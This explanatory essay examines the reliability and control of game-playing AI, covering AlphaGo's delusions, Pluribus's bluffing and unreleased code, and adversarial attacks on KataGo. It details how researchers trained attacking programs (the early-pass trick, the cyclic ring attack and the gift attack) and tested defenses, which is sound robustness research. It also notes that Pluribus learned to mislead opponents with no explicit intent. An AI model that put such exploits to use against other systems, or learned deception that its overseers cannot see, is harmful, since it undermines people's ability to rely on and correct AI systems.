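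AlphaGo resigned because its engineers had written a rule for when to do so. The version described in the first Nature paper resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%. For the match with Lee, the team set the threshold at 20%. Ordinary code compares the estimate with the threshold, much as Stockfish's code checks for a `stop` command, and the search does not weigh resigning against playing on.

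Unlike that command, the resignation rule depends on the program's own evaluation. At move 79 AlphaGo had just made its losing mistake, but the rule could not take effect because the program estimated its chance of winning at 70%. DeepMind later tested a similar rule for AlphaGo Zero by switching it off in a tenth of the self-play games and playing them to the end. It set the threshold so that AlphaGo Zero could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned. This guards against resigning too early, but it does not catch a program that keeps playing in a lost position because it overestimates its chances.

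Move 78 may not have been as strong as it seemed. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, studied the move overnight and concluded that it did not work. If he was right, AlphaGo missed a good answer. DeepMind's researchers went over the game with Redmond that evening and again at breakfast, but still could not fully explain the error.

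AlphaGo's developers had known that it could make this kind of error, but outsiders did not know until Lee won a game. David Silver, who led the project, later said that in about one game in five AlphaGo misjudged the position, sometimes for tens of moves, which the team called a delusion. He had therefore predicted that AlphaGo would win 4–1. The developers could estimate how often the program would fail, but could not predict in which positions.

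Silver said in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that DeepMind tried many remedies for the delusions and in the end relied on more trial-and-error learning, with no special training for the faulty positions. The team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and the fully trained AlphaZero evaluated every one correctly. When the researchers restarted training from new random networks, the same delusions were fixed in roughly the same order.

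This is good evidence that the repair worked on the weaknesses DeepMind had found, since the result was repeatable and the developers had not patched the positions one by one. It is much weaker evidence about weaknesses nobody had found, because the 100 positions were all known failures. A program can pass all of them and still have other weaknesses, as later work on KataGo showed.

### Can observers spot a mistake?

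Game 4 also weakened a claim that Yudkowsky had written after game 2 and posted during game 3, while AlphaGo was winning. He thought that people watching such a program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will play. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one of the program's developers also said that they had no idea what moves it would come up with.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that people cannot see AlphaGo's mistakes either. If an expert thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that the expert has misjudged one of the moves. He compared this to stock prices, which are sometimes wrong, although an ordinary person who thinks they can predict which way a price will move is probably mistaken. In his view, an observer's best explanation of any move is that it leads to a win, and remarks such as "the program doesn't understand the center" add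 nothing to that explanation.

After the loss he added a note saying that game 4 had at least partly invalidated the post. He described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs", a program whose odd moves were mostly too clever for people to understand but occasionally bad. He wondered whether the close scores, which he had explained as efficient play, might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search. He also thought he might have underestimated what he called the Kasparov Window, the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still understand its flaws and sometimes beat it. He did not know whether the flaw in AlphaGo was fundamental or a surface bug.

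Game 5 gave some support to his original claim. Around move 58, AlphaGo let Lee capture a group of its stones that it could have rescued. Fan calls the choice foolish by the standards of a human looking for the best move. Hassabis said AlphaGo seemed to have made "quite a big mistake", according to DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. Silver later recalled that until the last few moves, the team was convinced it was watching another delusion. But AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed when the stones died. It climbed to 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. Fan thinks it may have missed a chance to settle the game early, but the dead stones later proved useful.

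Games 4 and 5 together do not support a general rule that people have to trust a system whose judgment exceeds their own, which is the lesson Silver drew. In both games, AlphaGo made a move that experts considered a mistake, and its estimated chance of winning stayed high. The experts were right in game 4, but AlphaGo was right in game 5. The developers could read the estimate but had no independent way to check it at the time, because none of them played Go as well as AlphaGo.

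Yudkowsky maintained that his claim still held for chess, where programs had been far stronger than people for years and where, he wrote, nobody could see a flaw in their play with the naked eye. Stockfish's trouble with fortresses is only a partial counterexample, because his claim was about moves, and an error in evaluating a position need not lead to a bad move. The claim remains a good rule about moves for a person without a computer who disagrees with a chess engine.

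## Pluribus: hidden cards, bluffing and a program kept private

Unlike Stockfish and AlphaGo, which can see the whole board, a poker program has to act without seeing its opponents' cards. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, plays against five opponents at once. It bluffs and picks many of its actions at random, so its individual actions are harder to predict than a chess engine's. Its developers kept the code private.

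Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise, and these are the only actions Pluribus can take. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the player with the best five-card hand.

### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

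Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose this player uses a chess-style search that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will then play well, which here means choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Every choice is worth zero on average against such an opponent, so the search rates playing rock every time as highly as any other strategy. But a real opponent who notices the habit can play paper and win every round.

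In poker, it is a mistake to give each choice a fixed value, because the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player bets heavily only with excellent hands, the opponents can fold. Fixed values work in chess, where, as Facebook AI (2019) points out, a good move is good no matter how often the player would choose it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Equilibria are especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the rules favor neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

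### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned its basic strategy through counterfactual regret minimization. This method builds on a simpler rule called regret matching, which Neller and Lanctot trace to Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013). An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the action the program took. The program keeps a running total of each action's regret and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability.

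Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the program loses three rounds in a row. The numbers in each cell are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Program plays | Opponent plays | Regret added | New totals | Chances next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
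| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1, paper would have tied, which is 1 point better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The program therefore favors scissors in round 2.

After round 3 the program is again equally likely to play each move, but only by luck. If it wins the next round with rock against scissors, the totals become 3, 1 and 2, and it will play rock half the time in the round after that. The strategy can keep shifting like this, but Nebel and Mattmüller note in *Game Theory* that when both players of a two-player zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies over many rounds converge to an equilibrium.

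Counterfactual regret minimization applies the same idea to decisions throughout a game. Pluribus started by playing randomly against copies of itself. In each step of training, it simulated a hand, reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how the other available actions would have turned out, which it could do because it had access to all six players' strategies. It then raised the probability of the actions with the most regret.

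### From a blueprint to a bet

Hold'em has far too many situations to keep totals for each one, so Pluribus groups similar situations. It considers only 1 to 14 raise sizes at any point, although the rules allow thousands, and it also groups similar hands. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm (2019), counts about 2.4 billion meaningfully different combinations of private and shared cards in the last betting round. During training, Pluribus divided these into 200 groups and treated all the hands in a group identically.

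Training produces a rough strategy for the whole game, which the developers call the blueprint. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server and used no data from human games. Renting that much computing power would have cost about $144 at the time.

Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress, with finer distinctions between cards. The search often stops before the end of the hand. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors mistake, Pluribus lets every remaining player choose among four ways to continue from the stopping point, rather than giving that point a fixed value. The four options are the blueprint itself and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often.

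Suppose the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%. The version that favors folding multiplies the folding probability by five and rescales all three, giving about 56%, 28% and 17%. A lopsided plan scores poorly in the search because an opponent can switch to a continuation that exploits it.

Pluribus also estimates its opponents' cards. For each player, it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After a bet, it raises the probability of the pairs with which its own strategy would have made that bet. In effect, it assumes that its opponents play as it would. Brown and Sandholm call searching on this assumption "unsafe search" because it can produce strategies that an opponent could exploit badly, even in two-player games. They use it because it usually wins more in practice than the safer alternatives, and they restart each search from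 the beginning of the betting round to reduce the risk.

### What happens in a bluff

Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, describes a hand in which Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs. It kept betting as the shared cards did not improve its hand. By the end, its only remaining opponent was the professional Linus Loeliger, the pot held 7,200 chips, and Pluribus bet its last 6,550. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

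To call, he had to risk 6,550 chips to win 13,750. If his kings could beat only a bluff, calling would break even when Pluribus was bluffing 6,550 / (6,550 + 13,750) of the time, or about 32%. He should always call if it bluffed more often than that and always fold if it bluffed less often. His decision was difficult because neither choice gave him an advantage near 32%.

Pluribus aims for this kind of balance. Before it acts, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets do not give away its cards. It then follows the strategy for its actual hand. If that strategy is to bet 30% of the time and fold 70%, it chooses at random with those probabilities. The professional Darren Elias called this mixing the program's major strength and said most people cannot randomize so consistently.

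Pluribus learned to bluff through self-play, without examples of bluffing or instructions on when to do it. Its probability of betting with some weak hands rose because those bets won chips. Noam Brown told BBC News that bluffing is "mathematical behaviour" and that the program does not see it as dishonest.

Pluribus's bet against Loeliger was deception if the word means profiting from someone's false belief, but not if it means intending to plant a false belief in a particular person. Pluribus had no information about who Loeliger was or how he tended to play. Libratus was similar. Sandholm and Brown said in a question-and-answer session that it never looked at its opponents' cards, even after they were revealed.

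Pluribus calculates what an outside observer who knows its strategy could infer about its cards from its bets. A well-balanced bluff still works against an opponent who knows exactly how often the program bluffs but not which bets are bluffs. All players also know that the rules let anyone bet with any hand, so a bet is not a promise or a statement about the cards. Cicero, a later program that negotiated with people in words, is a harder case.

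Pluribus's bluffs seem deceptive in effect but not in intent. This is only partly reassuring, because a program trained purely for results learned to mislead people without any part of its code representing deceit. A developer searching the code for an intention to deceive would have found nothing. The bluffing was harmless because Pluribus could take only a few kinds of action. It could mislead the other players through its bets, but it had no way to misreport its cards to the developers, who could read them directly.

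### The two experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, here 100 chips, so ten of these units equal one chip.

| | Five people, one Pluribus | One person, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, playing five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, playing separately |
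| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's average win | 47.7 | 32.7 per hand against the human |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The standard error measures how far luck is likely to have moved the result. Poker involves so much luck that good players can lose over 10,000 hands, so the developers used a technique called AIVAT to remove some of it. When Pluribus is dealt a very strong hand, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what that hand was worth. It also uses the program's known probabilities to average over actions it could have taken and hands it could have held. This cut the variance by a factor of about nine, and therefore the standard error by a factor of about three. Without AIVAT, the standard error in the first column would have been around 75, and a win of 47.7 could easily have been due to luck.

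Even with the correction, that win is only 1.9 standard errors above zero. Pluribus was probably better than this group of professionals, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The developers could not apply the full correction to individual people in the mixed games, because nobody knows how likely a person is to choose each action.

After the paper was finished, Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker, also played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI reported that he lost 5 in the units above, with a standard error of 10, which is consistent with breaking even. "Superhuman" therefore describes the results against the professionals as a group better than the result against Loeliger.

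In the mixed games, the players shared $50,000 according to how well they did, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in Pluribus. They could take as long as they liked over a decision, and the developers did not disguise which player was the program. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that nobody found a reliable way to beat it.

In a press report republished by Portside, Elias said that an earlier version of Pluribus bluffed too often and had other bad habits. The developers took suggestions from him and other players, then modified and retrained the program, and he could no longer find any weaknesses. Correcting Pluribus was therefore straightforward once a person had noticed the problem. But 12 days of play by people is a limited search for problems. Noam Brown himself said in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at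 the poker table* that if a system deployed on a large scale has weaknesses, somebody will find them, and Pluribus never faced that test in public.

### What the developers could not guarantee

For some simpler forms of poker, researchers have much stronger evidence of a program's skill than a match can provide. In 2015, a group at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of bets. Spice reports in *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* that the group's strategy is so close to optimal that a person could play against it for a lifetime without winning by a statistically significant margin. This holds against any opponent, including ones the group never tested.

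Brown and Sandholm concede that they have no such guarantee for Pluribus. With more than two players, their training method may not reach an equilibrium at all, and reaching one might not help. In their example, several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks a different arrangement and takes their own place in it, two of them may end up side by side, which is not an equilibrium even though every player followed an equilibrium strategy.

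The developers therefore set a practical goal of consistently beating strong human players. The match results support predictions about opponents who play roughly like these professionals, but they give no upper bound on how much Pluribus might lose to a very different opponent or to several opponents working together.

Pluribus also does not adapt to its opponents, which makes it easier to predict. It will not start bluffing more against a person who always folds to large bets, so it misses some profits, but it keeps playing the same way it did when the developers tested it. For the same reason, copies of it could not learn to cooperate against Elias or Ferguson. But if an opponent found a flaw, Pluribus would keep making the same mistake until someone retrained it.

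Pluribus's randomness matters less for control than it might seem. An opponent cannot tell whether its next bet is a bluff, and its developers cannot predict which action it will draw. But the developers can read the probabilities before the draw and check over many hands that the program's actions match them. This is a more sensible test than predicting each action, because the program randomizes on purpose.

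### Keeping the code private

The developers published a detailed outline of Pluribus's algorithms but withheld the working code. They wrote in their paper that because people play poker commercially, the risk of releasing the code outweighs the benefits. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that a release would probably have spread superhuman poker programs and disrupted online poker. Noam Brown told BBC News that neither he nor Facebook planned to use Pluribus in real games.

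Pluribus's developers kept it private, as AlphaGo's did, so nobody can download it to cheat. But this protects against cheating only to the extent that similar programs are hard to build. The published outline made building one easier, and expensive hardware was not much of an obstacle. Pluribus played on two ordinary processors, and Noam Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone with only a slight loss of strength.

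One remaining obstacle was that every player in the experiments started each hand with 10,000 chips, while in ordinary cash games the amounts vary between players and hands. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) says that earlier superhuman programs generally assumed particular chip counts or bet sizes, and that retraining them for others took too long to do during play. The paper presents ReBeL, a later program from Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook that can handle any amounts within seconds. They called cheating the most immediate risk of the work and, partly for that reason, again withheld the poker code. They instead released a version for Liar's Dice, a dice game that people play less competitively.

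People were already running bots in online poker before Pluribus existed, so withholding these programs could not keep bots out. Poker sites ban bots and close the accounts they catch using them. As with cheating at chess, the closures do not show how many bots go undetected.

### Licensing for defense

The developers kept the poker program private, but the techniques behind it were already in commercial use. Sandholm founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which hold exclusive licenses to game-solving technology from his laboratory. According to the Science paper, the licensed code makes up the bulk of Pluribus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) says that Strategic Machine applies the technology to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defense and intelligence.

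Carnegie Mellon and Facebook agreed that the poker-specific code they had written together would not go into defense applications. A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that defense had been "front and center" during the work on Libratus, and that the company wanted to make its position clear. The exclusion does not restrict much, since Sandholm told Quartz that the new code was useless for anything except poker, while the general methods remained available to Strategy Robot.

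The company had military customers before Pluribus played its matches. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reports that the company received a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million in August 2018 and was adapting the laboratory's technology for uses such as war games and simulations. The contract database HigherGov lists another $2.7 million from the Air Force for work on planning problems between December 2020 and August 2022. The project description cites the laboratory's superhuman results in two-player and multiplayer games as a reason to fund the work.

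Pluribus's record in poker doesn't show that these military systems are reliable. In poker, the rules are exact and a bad decision loses chips. A military planning system relies on a simulation that may be wrong, and people may act on its advice in the real world. The Pentagon is still interested in the approach. In a May 2026 call for proposals, summarized by Sweetspot (2026), it seeks a program that learns through self-play to find approximate equilibria in large war games with hidden information. The program must outperform expert human planners and produce plans that people can interpret.

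## KataGo: a serious weakness found after years of superhuman play

People had only 12 days to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, and no outsider could study a copy. But anyone has been able to study KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, since David Wu published it in 2019, and Go players, including professionals, use it for practice and analysis. In 2022 researchers found a trick that beat it almost every time, though even novices can learn to defend against it.

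KataGo learns by AlphaZero's method. Wu made the method far more efficient, partly by training the network to also predict which player will end up with each point on the board. Volunteers have supplied the computing power since November 2020. By July 2026, 1,413 of them had contributed more than 95 million training games, according to KataGo's training page.

### Training against a frozen opponent

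An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes one particular opponent blunder and need not be good in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). During a game, their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's weights. KataGo did not learn from the games, so the attacker faced an opponent that did not change.

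The attacker trained by playing against KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. An untrained attacker would have lost every game and learned slowly, so the researchers started with early, weaker versions of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved on to later versions and gave them more search.

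The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules in these tests, the stones on the board generally count as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no opposing stones border it. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for the empty areas that the scattered stones bordered. When KataGo played straight from its network, without search, the attacker won 99.9% of the games. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

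Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, so some observers suspected that KataGo was just following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. The researchers easily blocked the passing trick by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it found a much more fundamental weakness.

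### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of those points, the whole group comes off. The second attacker leads KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring, which is why Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. In the simplified example below, X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the attacker's, and dots are empty points. The attacker's outer stones are safe in this example.

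```
O O . O O O . O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
. X O . . . O X .
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O O
```

KataGo's ring of 20 stones surrounds 12 of the attacker's stones, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring. The ring touches five empty points, all on the outside, while the inner group touches three, all in its middle. Whoever first fills all the empty points touching the other side's group captures it.

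Suppose the attacker fills one of the five. KataGo can still safely play elsewhere. The attacker then fills another, leaving three. If KataGo now starts filling the middle, it captures the inner stones just in time. If it plays elsewhere again, both sides need three more moves to capture and it is the attacker's turn, so KataGo loses the ring.

A person can count the points and respond in time, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

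Nobody has fully explained the error. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, Wu wrote that all the Go programs had learned the same faulty way of judging which groups live or die. Another member objected that this was guesswork because nobody had reverse-engineered the networks. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for Wu's view. They compared a position containing a ring with one where a single-stone difference broke the ring. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. This shows roughly where the network treats rings differently, but not what rule it has learned.

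### The attacker's results

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo did, and each visit in the table is one look-ahead of that search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

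Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search clearly helps it resist the attack, but this defense is slow and incomplete. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and with only 50 games played at that setting, the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker used only 600 search visits per move, and adding more did not help, so it probably does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

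This attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateur club players beat the attacker, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among very strong players of games like Go. If that were true here, KataGo's years of wins against strong opponents would be good evidence that weak ones had no chance.

Two other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should never beat a superhuman program.

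Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, did much better after studying the attacker's games, and he played without computer help. *Human Games*, a page of his results, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each set to 100,000 visits. In another game, he gave the KataGo bot a head start of nine stones and still won. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with such a head start would beat practically any opponent.

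Other people have used the trick against several more programs, including FineArt, which the Chinese company Tencent has not released. Keeping a program private therefore protects it less when similar programs share its faults, because an attacker can practice on a public program and then try the same attack on the private one.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded quickly, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions in December 2022 and later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 50 test games against a network from May 2023. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network, with the network using 4,096 visits per move.

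In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this up by testing three defenses. They think a robust program should not lose through blunders that a person would avoid, and that finding a new way to beat it should take a lot of computing power.

Researchers first tested the defense KataGo already had, which was training on positions from the attack. The strongest KataGo network from December 2023 had trained this way for a year and never lost to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won up to 92% of its games with a slight variant of the old trick. That training took 8% of the computing power used for the defense. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks to its training. Another retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when the network used 65,536 visits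 per move.

The researchers also found a new weakness that did not involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a place where it would then have to take one back. The rules forbid taking it back because that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that was almost certain to be captured. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% of the defender's computing power, though it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo had the information it needed, since its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

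The second defense was nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the last round, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took 26% as much computing power as training the defender. Training a separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, took less than 5% as much. This attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

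For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighboring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is alive, and that this test fails on large groups. The researchers instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

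The type of network is therefore probably not the main cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a mistake can go unpunished because both players share it.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the safety organization FAR.AI, Wu gave a reason why training KataGo on examples of the attack did not fix the weakness. Rings vary in size, in how many empty points they touch and in whether the stones inside are alive. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, as in other races to capture, and some are hard even for professionals. Tseng and colleagues reply that the variants their attackers found look almost the same to people and are about equally easy to defend against. A person who understands the danger can recognize it in a new form, but KataGo's training did not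 carry over reliably from one form to another.

The problem may still be solvable. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, the attacker's training took 18 times as much computing power as the defender's, so a faster way to find attacks would let developers train against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it.

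### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has become stronger since those tests, and its developers are still working on its blind spots. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that training to correct particular misjudgments continued through 2025, and that neural networks for Go are still relatively weak with very large groups and races to capture. The release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental analysis tool added in October 2025. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can reuse that finding when the user returns to an earlier position.

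In the summer of 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither that announcement nor KataGo's release notes includes a test against a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness. However, KataGo has had more training on its blind spots than any version they tested, so it is likely to resist the old attacks, but whether it would resist new ones is uncertain.

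KataGo's strength in ordinary play is easier to judge. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, he began about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He took few risks and protected his lead.

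Shin's result was impressive because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who received the same handicap. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version while giving it nine stones. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the versions and conditions differed. They also measure different things, since Shin had to play well enough to keep a lead against a stronger player, while Pelrine only had to reach a kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

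### Strong play and perfect play

Go is too large for anyone to know the best move in most positions. In smaller games, researchers can check every move against an exact solution. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) did this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* for programs they trained by AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it, along with all the squares below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses.

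The researchers also trained versions with the solver's best moves as extra examples. They tested every version in 60 full games per setting and on a small sample of positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Full games without a mistake | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
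| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

With standard training, no program played a perfect game in these settings. Some of the Connect Four mistakes may be minor, because the solver rates a quick win above a slow one. The programs were small and experimental, so their error rates are weak evidence about KataGo's. Using the solver's moves helped a great deal, but that is possible only for solved games.

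The last row is the most useful for judging a clean record. The program in that row made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It played both sides of every full game from the same starting board, so those games tested only the positions that its own play led to.

People have overestimated game programs in this way before. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a study of Awari, a game in which players move seeds between pits. Two leading programs had a reputation for almost perfect play, but when researchers checked their moves against a database of perfect moves, they found that the programs had chosen correctly only 82% and 87% of the time.

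### A failure of competence or of control?

KataGo appeared to have no serious weakness for about three years after its release. Strong players used it heavily, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Wu had tested other Go networks on ring-shaped groups a couple of years earlier and found that the networks handled them badly, but nobody had turned this into a reliable way to win.

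The attack worked on networks that KataGo's developers had finished training before the attacker existed, so the fault had been there throughout those years. Neither ordinary play nor self-play exposed it, because strong players, including copies of KataGo, have little reason to steer toward such odd positions. Millions more such games would have provided little information about positions they almost never reach.

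Someone defending the clean safety record of game-playing AIs could argue that KataGo's losses show incompetence rather than a loss of control. This is right about whether people could still stop the program and limit what it did. Its operators could still close it, and the attack gave it no new actions beyond placing a stone or passing. KataGo was also still choosing moves to win, but its evaluation of the position was badly wrong.

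The reply is less convincing about whether people can rely on the system and foresee its failures, which are also part of controllability. KataGo's operators expected it to beat any human, but a person who knew the trick could make it lose almost at will, without touching its code or settings. Its operators could still stop it, but had no warning that they should. KataGo's estimated chance of winning, the obvious number to watch, stayed above 99% until the game was nearly lost. An automatic rule based on that estimate, like AlphaGo's rule for resigning, would have reacted too late.

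Known weaknesses can also help people keep control of a stronger system. But the researchers needed a frozen copy of KataGo and a lot of computing power to learn to exploit this one, and afterwards anyone could use it, not just KataGo's operators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. In those settings, even a system that its operators fully control could do serious damage before they notice the problem.

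## Game-playing methods applied to real equipment and real tasks

The methods behind AlphaZero and MuZero can work without an opponent. A programmer can turn a practical task into a one-player game by defining the possible actions, the score and the end of the game. DeepMind has done this for several tasks and has used a closely related method to control the cooling of buildings.

| Program | Task | One action | Reward |
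|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps | Choose three lists of small whole numbers | −1 per move, with a penalty for not finishing |
| AlphaDev | Write faster short programs | Add one processor instruction | Correct output and speed |
| AlphaProof | Prove mathematical statements | Write one proof step | −1 per step |
| MuZero-RC | Compress video | Choose how coarsely to store one frame | Doing better than its own past results |
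| BCOOLER | Cool buildings | Choose 12 equipment settings | Using less energy |

### Answers that people can check first

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, used AlphaTensor to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual method multiplies a pair of two-by-two matrices using eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, and applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

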